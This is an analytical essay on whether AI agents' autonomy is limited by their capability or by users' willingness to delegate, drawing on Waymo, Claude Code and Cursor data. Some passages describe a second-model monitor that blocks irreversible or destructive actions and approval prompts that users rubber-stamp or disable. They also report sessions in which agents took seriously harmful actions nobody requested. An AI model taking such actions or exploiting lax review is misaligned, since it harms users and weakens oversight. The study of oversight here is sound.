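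Waymo's experience on freeways shows that permission can shrink. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company began driverless freeway trips in California in November 2025, paused them in May after cars drove into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic the next day. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state.

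Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Its 271 million miles of good driving don't show that the ban was an overreaction, because that record is about other roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of its safety comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. The department also knew that the same fault had come back after Waymo said it had corrected it, which is more specific evidence than a crash rate and a reason to doubt the next correction.

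CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel during the ban, so its engineers will still get data. But the ban stops Waymo from adding to its record of driverless freeway trips, so the department will have to judge the correction largely on other evidence.

### Tasks nobody hands over

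Records of use are *selective data* because they cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate. Suppose a firm has 100 kinds of task and delegates the 60 that look safest, and the agent succeeds at 95% of them. The firm can't tell from this record how the agent would do on the other 40. It is wise to keep them back if the agent would succeed at only half, but it is probably doing a lot of unnecessary work if the agent would succeed at 94%.

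Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described this in 2017 as the problem of "selective labels", using judges' decisions about bail. The court finds out whether a defendant would return for his trial only if the judge releases him. The released defendants are a poor guide to the jailed ones, because the judge may have jailed people for reasons not in the file, such as how they behaved in court. Differences between judges help, because a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have jailed. Likewise, a bold firm can supply a record for tasks that a cautious one has never tried, provided the two firms' tasks are alike.

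Selective data cause more trouble when people learn from them. Jerker Denrell and James March analysed this problem in 2001 and called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose a hundred programmers each try an agent on two database jobs, and stop using it for such work if either job fails. If the agent's true success rate is 90%, about 81 of them see two successes, carry on and eventually learn the rate. The other 19 or so stop. Between them they saw 18 successes in 38 attempts, so they think a very good agent fails about half the time, and they will collect no further evidence that could correct that impression. If the true rate is 60%, about 36 programmers see two successes and carry on, but they soon see failures and learn that the agent is less reliable than it first seemed. Continued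 use therefore corrects overestimates of an agent, but mistaken caution can last because it stops people from using the agent.

This depends on what the disappointed programmer does next. If she goes back to doing the work by hand, her record of the agent's work ends, but if she keeps using the agent and reviews everything, a long run of good work can still change her mind. Refusing to let an agent act alone therefore harms learning much less than refusing to use it. Waymo also learns from freeway drives with specialists at the wheel, since engineers can work out afterwards what the car would have done if nobody had intervened.

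The effect can also arise inside the software. When Cursor's Tab model withholds a suggestion, users can't accept or reject it, so there is no feedback to show that the model should have offered it. Training partly guards against this by making the model's behavior somewhat random, so that it occasionally offers a suggestion it would otherwise have withheld. Few employers would let an agent take random actions on their payroll to learn from the results.

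A refusal to delegate can become justified over time. If nobody gives agents a certain kind of task, developers get no live data about it, and the agents may stay poor at it while improving at everything else. Someone who first refused because she underestimated the agent would be right a few years later, partly because she and others like her had refused. Simulated environments can substitute for live data, but only if a developer thinks the task is worth simulating.

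### A simulation of the loop

A small model shows how the two factors can move together. Ability and permission are again numbers of minutes, and autonomy is the smaller of the two. Ability starts at 100 and permission at 20. In each period,

new ability = ability + 5 + 0.2 × autonomy

new permission = permission + ¼ × (ability − permission)

All the numbers are invented. The 5 stands for what developers achieve without outside users, and the 0.2 for what they learn from use. People close a quarter of the gap between what they allow and what the agent can do.

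| Period | Ability | Permission (and autonomy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 109 | 40 |
| 2 | 122 | 57 |
| 3 | 138 | 73 |
| 5 | 181 | 107 |
| 10 | 354 | 223 |

Permission is what limits the agent's autonomy in every period. It never catches up with ability, because ability keeps rising, and in the long run it settles at about two-thirds of ability. But permission always moves towards ability, so if ability had stayed at 100, permission could never have passed 100.

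Permission limits autonomy at first, but extra ability adds more over time. Ten extra minutes of permission at the start add ten minutes of autonomy at once and about nine in period 10. Ten extra minutes of ability at the start add nothing at first, but by period 3 they add more autonomy than the extra permission does, and in period 10 they add about 17 minutes.

Changing the rules gives quite different results after ten periods:

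| Version of the model | Ability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 354 | 223 |
| Permission stays at 20 | 190 | 20 |
| Ability stays at 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Ability gains 20 a period, whatever the use | 300 | 220 |
| People learn only as far as they delegate | 246 | 101 |

In the fourth version, developers learn nothing from outside users and make steady progress by other means, such as simulated environments. Autonomy ends at 220 minutes, compared with 223 with the loop, so someone who saw only the final figure could not tell whether use had driven the improvement. Autonomy rises by exactly 20 minutes every period without the loop and accelerates with it, but real data would be too noisy to separate the two over the first few periods.

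The original rule for permission is also too optimistic, because it lets people learn what the agent can do without trying it. In the last version, the share of the gap that people close is proportional to the share of the agent's ability they already use. They start by using a fifth of it, so at first they close a twentieth of the gap instead of a quarter. Autonomy reaches 101 minutes after ten periods, less than half as much as before, and ability is also lower because there is less use to learn from. If permission starts at zero, it stays there, even as the agent's ability rises from 100 minutes to 150.

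## How product design changes both factors

In the simulation, people gave an agent more time only as they learned what it could do. A software update can increase that time overnight, even if the model and users stay the same. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability and operating environment.

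### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They describe five levels of autonomy, each with a different role for the user. To show that the model doesn't determine the level, they imagine the same agent handling the same request at all five. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

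| Level | User's role | How the research proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan and split the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and feedback along the way |
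| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

The example shows that a designer can limit a capable agent's autonomy. At level 1, the agent may be able to plan the research, but it leaves the planning to the user. Moving a weak agent to a higher level is harder. A developer can build one that never asks for help, but it will mostly fail unless, as Feng and colleagues note, its tasks are simple and well defined.

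Their proposed measure of autonomy also depends on capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise the testers repeat the tasks with more and more user involvement until it does. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks alone, 85% when a user handles approvals and 95% when the user also gives feedback. It is a level 5 agent if the threshold is 50%, level 4 if it is 80% and level 3 if it is 90%. A better model could reach a higher level with the same design, and so could the same model if the testers chose a lower threshold. An agent may also get a low level either because it can't do the tasks alone or because its developer made it stop and wait for an answer.

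Users don't always keep the role a designer gives them, either. In June 2026, when Claude Code still started users in Manual mode, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had switched the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about some commands.

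A user who approves everything without reading it has in effect moved from approver to observer. Feng and colleagues call this danger "meaningless rubber stamping". They also point out that an agent that can earn money on its own once a user clicks "approve" poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

The designer chooses where people start and which other settings they can reach, but how long they stay depends partly on the agent's reliability. If a company started everyone at level 5 with an agent that ruined one job in three, its users would soon look for the manual setting. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent's behaviour can trigger a similar change under a rule Anthropic wrote. If the second model, which checks the agent's actions, blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

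### Three design changes and the threshold

A review costs $10 and a missed failure costs $200, so the programmer's delegation threshold (1 − v/L) is 95%, and she reviews the work of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. The table shows how each of three product improvements, made alone, would affect her decision.

| Change | Cost of review | Cost of missed failure | Threshold | Success rate | Does she review? | Average cost per job |
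|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $200 | 95% | 90% | Yes | $10 |
| Undo function | $10 | $50 | 80% | 90% | No | $5 |
| Automatic tests | $10 | $200 | 95% | 96% | No | $8 |
| Quicker review | $4 | $200 | 98% | 90% | Yes | $4 |

The undo function gives the agent more autonomy, even though the agent succeeds no more often and the programmer is no more inclined to take risks. With this agent, the function changes her decision only if it cuts the loss below $100, so cutting it to $120 makes no difference. The function also helps only with harm that somebody notices and can reverse. For example, it may restore the old payment library, but it won't refund customers whom the new one has charged twice.

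According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check by a second model, because the programmer can review those edits later through version control, which keeps a history of every change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show how recoverable an action is. This would not change how much the user could actually lose, but it could correct a mistaken belief about it.

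Automatic tests raise the agent's capability, which includes its tools. Suppose that the tests catch two-thirds of the failures and that the agent's second attempt at those jobs succeeds 90% of the time. The success rate then rises from 90% to 0.90 + 0.10 × ⅔ × 0.90, or 96%. The assumed success rate for second attempts is generous, because some agents reliably fail at certain tasks and would fail at them again. If the tests do work this well, the programmer stops reviewing, as she did with the undo function. A record of which jobs she reviewed would look the same in both cases.

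Quicker review, perhaps through a clear summary of what the agent changed, has the opposite effect. The programmer was already reviewing the 90% agent, so she continues. If she already had the automatic tests, however, she would have been leaving the agent alone at 96%. Quicker review would raise her threshold to 98%, so she would start reviewing again and the agent would lose autonomy. Her average cost would nevertheless fall from $8 to $4 a job, so more autonomy is not always a sign of a better product.

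The same arithmetic shows that a design with frequent safety prompts can make checking the agent not worthwhile. Suppose Manual mode produces 200 prompts during a long job, each takes 15 seconds to read, and the programmer's time is worth $60 an hour. Reviewing the job now costs $50, which lowers her threshold to 75%, so she should let the 90% agent run unchecked. If she could instead approve one overall plan in three minutes, and this caught failures equally well, her threshold would be 98.5% and checking the same agent would be worthwhile.

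*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn on "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once"), which approves every action automatically, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports that the study examined.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

In auto mode, a second model tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and allows the rest. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on 14 August, though users who had already set a different default kept it and companies on the Enterprise plan at first had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

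Anthropic justified the change partly with figures on how people used the old prompts. Besides the 97% approval rate for single actions, it reported that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product, and outsiders can't check them.

Users might approve 97% of requests because the requests are harmless, because they don't read the prompts, or because they trust the agent. Suppose users reject a request only when they notice that it is bad. If 3% of requests are bad and users notice all of them, they reject 3%. If 20% are bad and users notice only 15% of those, they also reject 3%. The approval rate is the same in both cases, even though the first agent is much safer and its users are much more attentive.

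*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an earlier approval rate of 93%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the rejection rate has more than halved. This could be because the agents improved or because users grew more tired of reviewing requests.

The rejected plans suggest that users don't simply trust whatever the agent proposes. But plans appear less often than single commands and give the user more to judge by, and she may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it considers. A request to run a file called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Users may therefore approve commands so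 readily because they can't tell what the commands would do.

Habit also seems to make reviews less careful. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were short of time. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. If the programmer's reviews caught the same share of failures, each review would prevent an average of only $27 of a $200 loss, and her threshold would fall from 95% to 63%.

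The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, much like the students who deleted made-up users in the experiment by Dizon and colleagues. People may be more careful with their own projects. But low stakes don't explain why the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The most likely reason is fatigue or habit, unless the less careful testers also saw the most prompts.

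Harmless requests and prompts approved without reading probably both raised the approval rate, so it is poor evidence of trust. Users started a quarter of sessions without prompts, but that isn't clear evidence of confidence in the agent either. Some may trust it, while others may find the prompts unbearable.

Auto mode may also make the agent more reliable. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is suggestive at best. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and a model graded the sessions. If the difference is real, the same update both removed most of the approval prompts and made the agent's failures less harmful.

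### When Cursor made its agent the default

Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt it, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, had a better comparison in a 2025 study of Cursor. The company had already released its coding agent when it made the agent the default, so the change gave customers no new ability. Schulz (2025) summarises the study in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, written for Cursor, where he is president. Sarkar used a method called *difference-in-differences* to compare the growth in output at organisations that had used Cursor since before the agent's release with the growth at others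 that did not use it during the period. He found a relative increase of 39% in merged pull requests, as if the comparison firms had gone from 100 a week to 110 and the Cursor firms from 100 to 153.

The average pull request changed about as many lines and files as before, so the extra output does not seem to have come from splitting the work into smaller pieces. It does not seem to have come from obviously worse code either, since firms did not reverse merged changes significantly more often and the share of work that fixed bugs fell slightly.

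The sample for this result was small, however. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that the result came from 24 organisations using Cursor and eight that were not, although the wider study covered 1,000. One unusual firm among the eight could noticeably change the result. Cursor's customers may also have received better models during the same months, in which case some of the increase came from capability rather than the default.

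*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) suggests that gains from Cursor may fade. It uses the same method to compare open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. It finds a large but temporary increase in speed, and a lasting increase in the code's complexity and in warnings from programs that scan it for faults. The two studies measure different events, because these projects chose to start using Cursor, whereas the firms in Sarkar's study already used it when its default changed. Still, code that is harder to maintain could eventually make people less willing to rely on the agent.

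The amount of merged code is also a measure of output, and only an indirect measure of autonomy. A programmer could merge 39% more of the agent's work while still reading every line. A study summarised by MIT Sloan found that AI agents increased coding far more than finished products, because people still had to review the changes and launch the apps.

Sarkar's findings on experience are closer to the question of delegation. Programmers with one standard deviation more experience accepted the agent's code about 6% more often, while junior programmers were more likely to accept suggestions from Cursor's Tab model. Schulz had expected inexperienced programmers to accept more from the agent as well, and offers three possible explanations:

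- Experienced programmers may be better at instructing the agent, so that it succeeds more often for them.
- They may be more confident that they can judge its code, and so more willing to accept it.
- They may give it better-defined tasks.

The first explanation is that the agent can do more with some users than with others. Anthropic's research on Claude Code supports this, finding that success depends on how well people understand the problem they want to solve. The second explanation concerns willingness to delegate, and the third concerns the mix of tasks. Acceptance rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and accepting code after reading it is different from letting the agent work unsupervised.

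Cursor's data also show use rising after the models improved. Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, describes a study with Sarkar of 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Weekly messages per user rose by 44%, with messages about simple work rising by 22% and those about complex work by 68%. Users began by doing more of the same kind of work and moved to complex work only four to six weeks later, whereas the default could change in a day. The study suggests that developers needed time to discover what the better models could do and that firms needed time to reorganise.

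### Whether design is a third factor

The threshold formula has no separate term for design, although Anthropic's view of autonomy as "co-constructed" seems to put the product on the same footing as the model and the user. The undo function changes the loss, the automatic tests change the success rate, and the quicker review changes the cost of checking. If the programmer knew all three numbers and chose deliberately, she would give the same autonomy to any two products with the same numbers. To this extent, design affects autonomy by changing capability and willingness.

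Even so, people can disagree about which of the two changed when the undo function cut L from $200 to $50. Someone who measures only the agent's success rate will attribute its extra autonomy to greater willingness to delegate, while someone who measures reliability, which includes how limited the harm is, will say that the agent has improved.

Defaults fit the formula less well. On 13 August, a Claude Code user could already have switched to auto mode by pressing two keys. If she had never looked at the settings, her next session, on 14 August, began in auto mode, although the agent and her attitude to risk were the same. Even if we include the effort of changing a setting in the formula, two keystrokes are too little effort to explain much. More likely, she had never made a decision, and Anthropic made it for her by setting the default. A default can therefore be the binding limit on autonomy,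 because changing it raises autonomy immediately even if ability and willingness stay the same.

A product may also lack the option a user wants. Before auto mode existed, a programmer might have been willing to let an agent run if software checked its actions, but not without any check. She had to answer the permission prompts, turn them off or set up a sandbox, which isolates the agent but takes effort to maintain. The model could have done the work and she was willing to delegate it with a software check, but nobody had built a product that provided one. If a developer leaves an option out because it considers the option unsafe, the omission reflects the developer's own unwillingness to delegate; otherwise, it is a gap in the product.

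Design is thus a third factor in the short run, when people follow defaults or lack an option they would use. Its independent effect probably shrinks as people gain experience, since almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written their own rules before Anthropic changed the default. An update can raise autonomy in a day, but many people will switch to the manual setting if the agent then starts wrecking their work.

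## What evidence could show which factor is the limit

Suppose Claude Code's users let it work alone for up to 25 minutes last year and up to 45 minutes this year. Those figures alone don't show whether the agent became able to work for longer or its users became more willing to let it. Economists face the same problem with supply and demand. In 1927 Elmer Working pointed out that a chart of a product's past prices and sales doesn't necessarily show its demand curve, because each point is where supply and demand met. The points lie along the demand curve if only supply moved, for example because of frosts and good harvests, and along the supply curve if only demand moved, for example because of changing fashions. If both moved, a line through the points describes neither curve.

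Agents may be a harder case, because their autonomy can be limited by whichever is smaller, their capability or people's willingness to delegate. Ray Fair and Dwight Jaffee analysed markets with a similar problem in 1972, using American housing as their example. When prices adjust too slowly to balance a market, the amount sold is the smaller of supply and demand, and the records show only that the other was at least as large. Likewise, if a programmer stops an agent after 45 minutes of good work, we learn that it could work for at least 45 minutes, but not how much longer it could have continued.

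Fair and Jaffee looked for signs of whether supply or demand was limiting sales in a market. A rising price, for example, suggests that buyers want more than sellers are offering. For agents, the reason a run ended can serve as the sign. Getting stuck suggests that the agent's ability was the limit, while stopping at a permission prompt points to what its user allows. If the agent finished the job, the run shows only how long the job was.

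Another remedy is a *shifter*, an event that changes only one of the two factors. For permission, the closest examples are Cursor's new default, which Sarkar studied, and the staggered rollout of Claude Code's auto mode, although auto mode also added a safety check that may have made the agent more reliable. A new model is an imperfect shifter of ability, because its announcement may also raise users' expectations of the agent the same day. California's ban immediately ended Waymo's driverless freeway trips in the state, but cutting any factor to zero makes it the limit. To find out what was limiting autonomy beforehand, we need an event that relaxes one factor.

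### Anthropic's argument from a smooth curve

The main attempt to identify the limit from usage records is a study Anthropic published in February 2026. It covered millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, which other firms use to build their own agents. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

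Autonomy increased smoothly across new model releases. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended purely on capability, it would jump with each release, so other factors must also contribute, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. The company treats the smooth increase as evidence of a deployment overhang.

The smooth rise counts against the simplest capability explanation, in which everyone switches to a new model at once and immediately gets longer runs. But people may switch over several weeks, so run lengths would rise gradually even if the new model were suddenly better. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which spreads any jump over a week.

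Gradual learning would have a similar effect. Suppose a new model immediately raises the time an agent can work from 60 minutes to 120. A user who had been allowing 40 minutes closes a quarter of the remaining gap each week, so she allows 60 minutes after one week, 75 after two and 86 after three. Her permission is the limit throughout, and Anthropic would be right that there is an overhang. Yet without the new model, the agent could not have worked for more than 60 minutes, however long she allowed. A smooth curve can therefore be evidence that permission is the limit this week without showing that the trend is caused by greater willingness rather than greater capability.

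The figure for the longest turns can also change while everyone uses the agent exactly as before. Suppose heavy users account for 1% of all turns. One in ten of their turns lasts more than 25 minutes, one in twenty lasts more than 45, and nobody else has turns that long. One turn in a thousand then exceeds 25 minutes. If heavy users' share rises to 2%, one in a thousand exceeds 45 minutes. Such a shift is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Claude Code was gaining users quickly, which would normally reduce heavy users' share. When the figure fell after mid-January, Anthropic suggested that this was partly because the number of users had doubled by mid-February, which changed who was using it, and that people had also returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Similar changes could have contributed to the rise.

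Anthropic found that experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible because somebody who approves every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt.

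However, the comparison may partly reflect which users stay. For example, 20 of 100 new users might approve everything automatically while the other 80 check each step. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. The most experienced users are unusual. Anthropic's chart includes only people who joined after 19 September, and the study appeared on 18 February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first sessions to their 750th would show how many changed. Even then, some of them might have wanted fewer prompts from the start and taken a while to change the default.

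These run times are also hard to compare with METR's time horizon because the horizon is measured in human working time. If Claude Opus 4.5 works seven times as fast as a skilled person, a task at its 50% horizon of nearly five hours would take it about 41 minutes. Anthropic gives about 42 minutes for the longest turns in its comparison, so on this assumption those turns were already about as long as the horizon allows, and there was no overhang among them. At twice human speed, the same task would take nearly two and a half hours, and the overhang would look large. The conclusion therefore depends on the model's speed relative to a person, which Anthropic did not measure. A faster model would also finish the same work in shorter turns, which would look like a loss of autonomy.

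Anthropic also sees a sign of an overhang in its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a doubled success rate is a large gain in capability (or in the employees' skill at using the agent), and people would step in less often when the agent failed less often. These figures fit the view that autonomy follows capability at least as well as they fit an overhang.

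The study's most useful evidence may be its list of reasons for stopping, which comes from 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). It also stopped to request missing passwords or access (12%) and to ask for approval (11%). When people interrupted, 32% did so to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked, 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 7% because they wanted to take the next step themselves.

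Permission and access account for about a quarter of the agent's own stops, while people mostly interrupt because of missing information or poor work. This suggests that neither capability nor willingness to delegate is the limit everywhere. Claude itself classified these reasons. They also cover turns of every length, so they may not explain why the longest turns ended. If Anthropic published the same list for the longest turn in every thousand, it would be better evidence about an overhang than the smoothness of the curve is.

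### Four tests from growth diagnostics

Growth diagnostics, which supplied the definition of a binding limit, also offers ways to find one. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out methods for identifying a country's constraints. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, phrases the paper's tests as four questions, which the table adapts to agents.

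| Question | Result that points to ability | Result that points to permission |
|---|---|---|
| What do people pay to relax? | Customers pay much more for a slightly better model | Customers pay for insurance or audits so that they can leave their present model alone |
| What responds when a limit moves? | Unsupervised work grows when the model improves and the rules stay the same | It grows when the rules loosen and the model stays the same |
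| What do people work around? | They split jobs into small steps and write long instructions | They turn off prompts or use agents their employer hasn't approved |
| Who thrives without the scarce thing? | Agents work alone on easy jobs, even where mistakes are costly | Agents work alone where mistakes are cheap, even on hard jobs |

Offering the programmer insurance would be a good test of which factor is the limit. She pays $10 for each review and loses $200 when she misses a failure. Suppose an insurer offers to pay her $200 whenever an unreviewed job fails. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the insurer has to charge at least $20 a job to break even, so she will keep paying $10 for reviews. If the agent succeeds 97% of the time but she believes the figure is 90%, an insurer who knows the true rate can charge $7 and still make a profit, and she will buy the policy and stop reviewing.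 If she turns it down at $7, she probably values reviewing for another reason, or fears a loss that the policy doesn't cover, such as embarrassment.

A thriving market in insurance against agents' mistakes would suggest that mistaken beliefs are holding autonomy back. If high premiums kept that market from developing, the agents probably aren't reliable enough. The test is imperfect because insured users may give the agent careless instructions. Existing figures on willingness to pay are less helpful. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, the median respondent would pay $10 once, or $5 a month, for an automated version of an everyday task, and nearly 30% of answers were zero. Those answers price the whole service, which requires both the ability to do the task and permission to do it.

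One way to test whether a factor is the limit is to see what changes when it improves. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare Thailand and Ghana, which both expanded schooling greatly after 1970. Income per person boomed in Thailand and stagnated in Ghana. More schooling evidently wasn't enough to raise incomes in Ghana, though it may have helped in Thailand. In the same way, if a new model scores much higher on benchmarks and a firm's agents still do no more work alone, ability was probably not the firm's limit. The firm would need to wait before concluding this, though, because Cursor's users took four to six weeks to start giving better models more complex work.

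People work around both factors. Many Claude Code users wrote rules to skip some of its permission prompts, which suggests that the defaults were too tight for them. Businesses that build their own agents put much of their effort into setting the agent's steps themselves. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and found that 16 had fixed the main sequence of steps in advance. One team's agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but not which step comes next.

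A fixed sequence like this may make up for a model that plans badly, but it also restrains a model that its owners don't trust to plan. One way to tell whether ability or permission is the limit is to see what the team does when a better planner comes out. If the team removes the sequence once the new model has done well in trials, the limit was ability, but if it keeps the sequence anyway, the limit is more likely to be permission.

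MCC explains its last question by comparing agents to animals. Camels thrive where water is scarce and hippos don't, so the animals in a place are a clue to what it lacks. Agents seem to thrive where people can check and undo their work. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its API, and that only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. The one team in Pan and colleagues' interviews that let its agent explore freely did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. This pattern looks like a shortage of permission, but it could also reflect limited capability, because software is the work that models do best.

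Comparing easy, high-stakes jobs with hard, low-stakes ones would be more informative. Paying a routine invoice is easy, but a mistake costs money. Speeding up a throwaway copy of a program can be very hard, but nobody minds if the attempt fails. If agents mostly work alone on the second kind of job, willingness to delegate is the limit. Anthropic's figures slightly support that conclusion, since a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. If capability were the limit, we would expect more human involvement in the complex tasks. But Anthropic offers two other explanations. People can't practically approve every step of a long task, and experienced users may set more of the complex ones.

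The tests can also mislead if someone runs them on only one factor. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report that one of the thorniest findings from more than a decade of growth diagnostics is how hard it can be to disprove a shortage of finance. A lack of trust in agents may be similarly hard to disprove, because a bank that delays a project can nearly always blame the delay on caution, even if the agent did badly in a trial. Santos and Hani insist that one can judge a constraint only relative to the others. For agents, that means asking the same firm all four questions about both ability and permission.

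### Surveys that separate desire from ability

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) measured the two factors separately for 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. The researchers asked 1,500 workers how much they would want an AI to do each task if it could do so completely, and asked 52 AI experts how far existing systems could do the same tasks. Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of tasks, even after the researchers had prompted them to consider their job security and their enjoyment of the work.

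Workers' desire to have AI do a task had a correlation of only 0.17 with experts' ratings of AI's ability to do it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the two can differ widely from task to task. However, the correlation is low partly because Shao and colleagues told workers to suppose that the AI could do the task, so an agent's present failings should not have affected their answers.

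The study sorts tasks into four zones, which nearly provides the count of tasks needed to settle the disagreement over what limits the whole economy. Permission is the more likely limit where experts thought agents capable but workers did not want them, and ability is the more likely limit where workers wanted automation but experts thought agents incapable. Some tasks lack both ability and permission. The remaining tasks have both, so if people still do them by hand, there must be another reason, such as cost, an employer's refusal or software that nobody has connected.

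These zones are only a rough guide to actual limits. The experts gave opinions rather than measuring success rates, and they agreed only moderately. An agent they considered capable might still fall short of a particular worker's delegation threshold. Workers can also want an agent their employer forbids, or have to use one they don't want. The ratings date from early 2025, so many tasks have probably moved out of the zones where agents were rated incapable.

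Shao and colleagues also report that for 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. This doesn't clearly show that workers were reluctant to delegate, because the question was how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A worker who answered "considerable" may have been happy to hand the task over but doubted that the AI could complete it alone, in which case she and the experts disagreed about the AI's ability. In the interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45% mentioned doubts about its accuracy, capability or reliability, and 23% mentioned losing their jobs.

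*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 American adults who had used AI nearly the same question about desire. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios from work and everyday life. Respondents wanted an AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They wanted the least automation for mental health and emotional support, and the most for travel and communication.

Trust was the strongest predictor of their answers. A person who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation, with the other measured factors held constant. If respondents had accepted the premise that the AI could do the task completely, their trust in it to complete the task should have mattered much less, so they may still have doubted its ability. Trust can also include confidence in an agent's honesty, but concern about privacy made no clear difference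 once the analysis allowed for the other factors. The survey therefore doesn't fully separate willingness from beliefs about ability, even though the researchers designed the question to do so.

The written answers show that people can want a lot of automation and still want to check the AI's work. 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or take some action itself, 66% asked for help or collaboration, and about a quarter asked for both. One respondent wanted an agent to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". So when people say in a survey that they want a lot of automation, that is weak evidence that they would leave an agent unreviewed. These respondents also probably liked AI more than most people do, since 62% had a positive or very positive attitude to it.

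A more useful question would state a success rate. The researchers could ask people whether they would leave a particular job unreviewed if the agent succeeded 90% of the time, then 95%, then 99%, then always. The answers would show how each person's willingness to delegate changes with the success rate, and whether they would refuse to delegate even to a perfect agent. People may still act differently from how they answer. For example, people who say they worry about privacy often click "accept" anyway.

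### What the builders of agents report

Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents, between July and October 2025, and focused on 86 systems in use or on trial. Among the 60 systems with data on autonomy, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in development, while only 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

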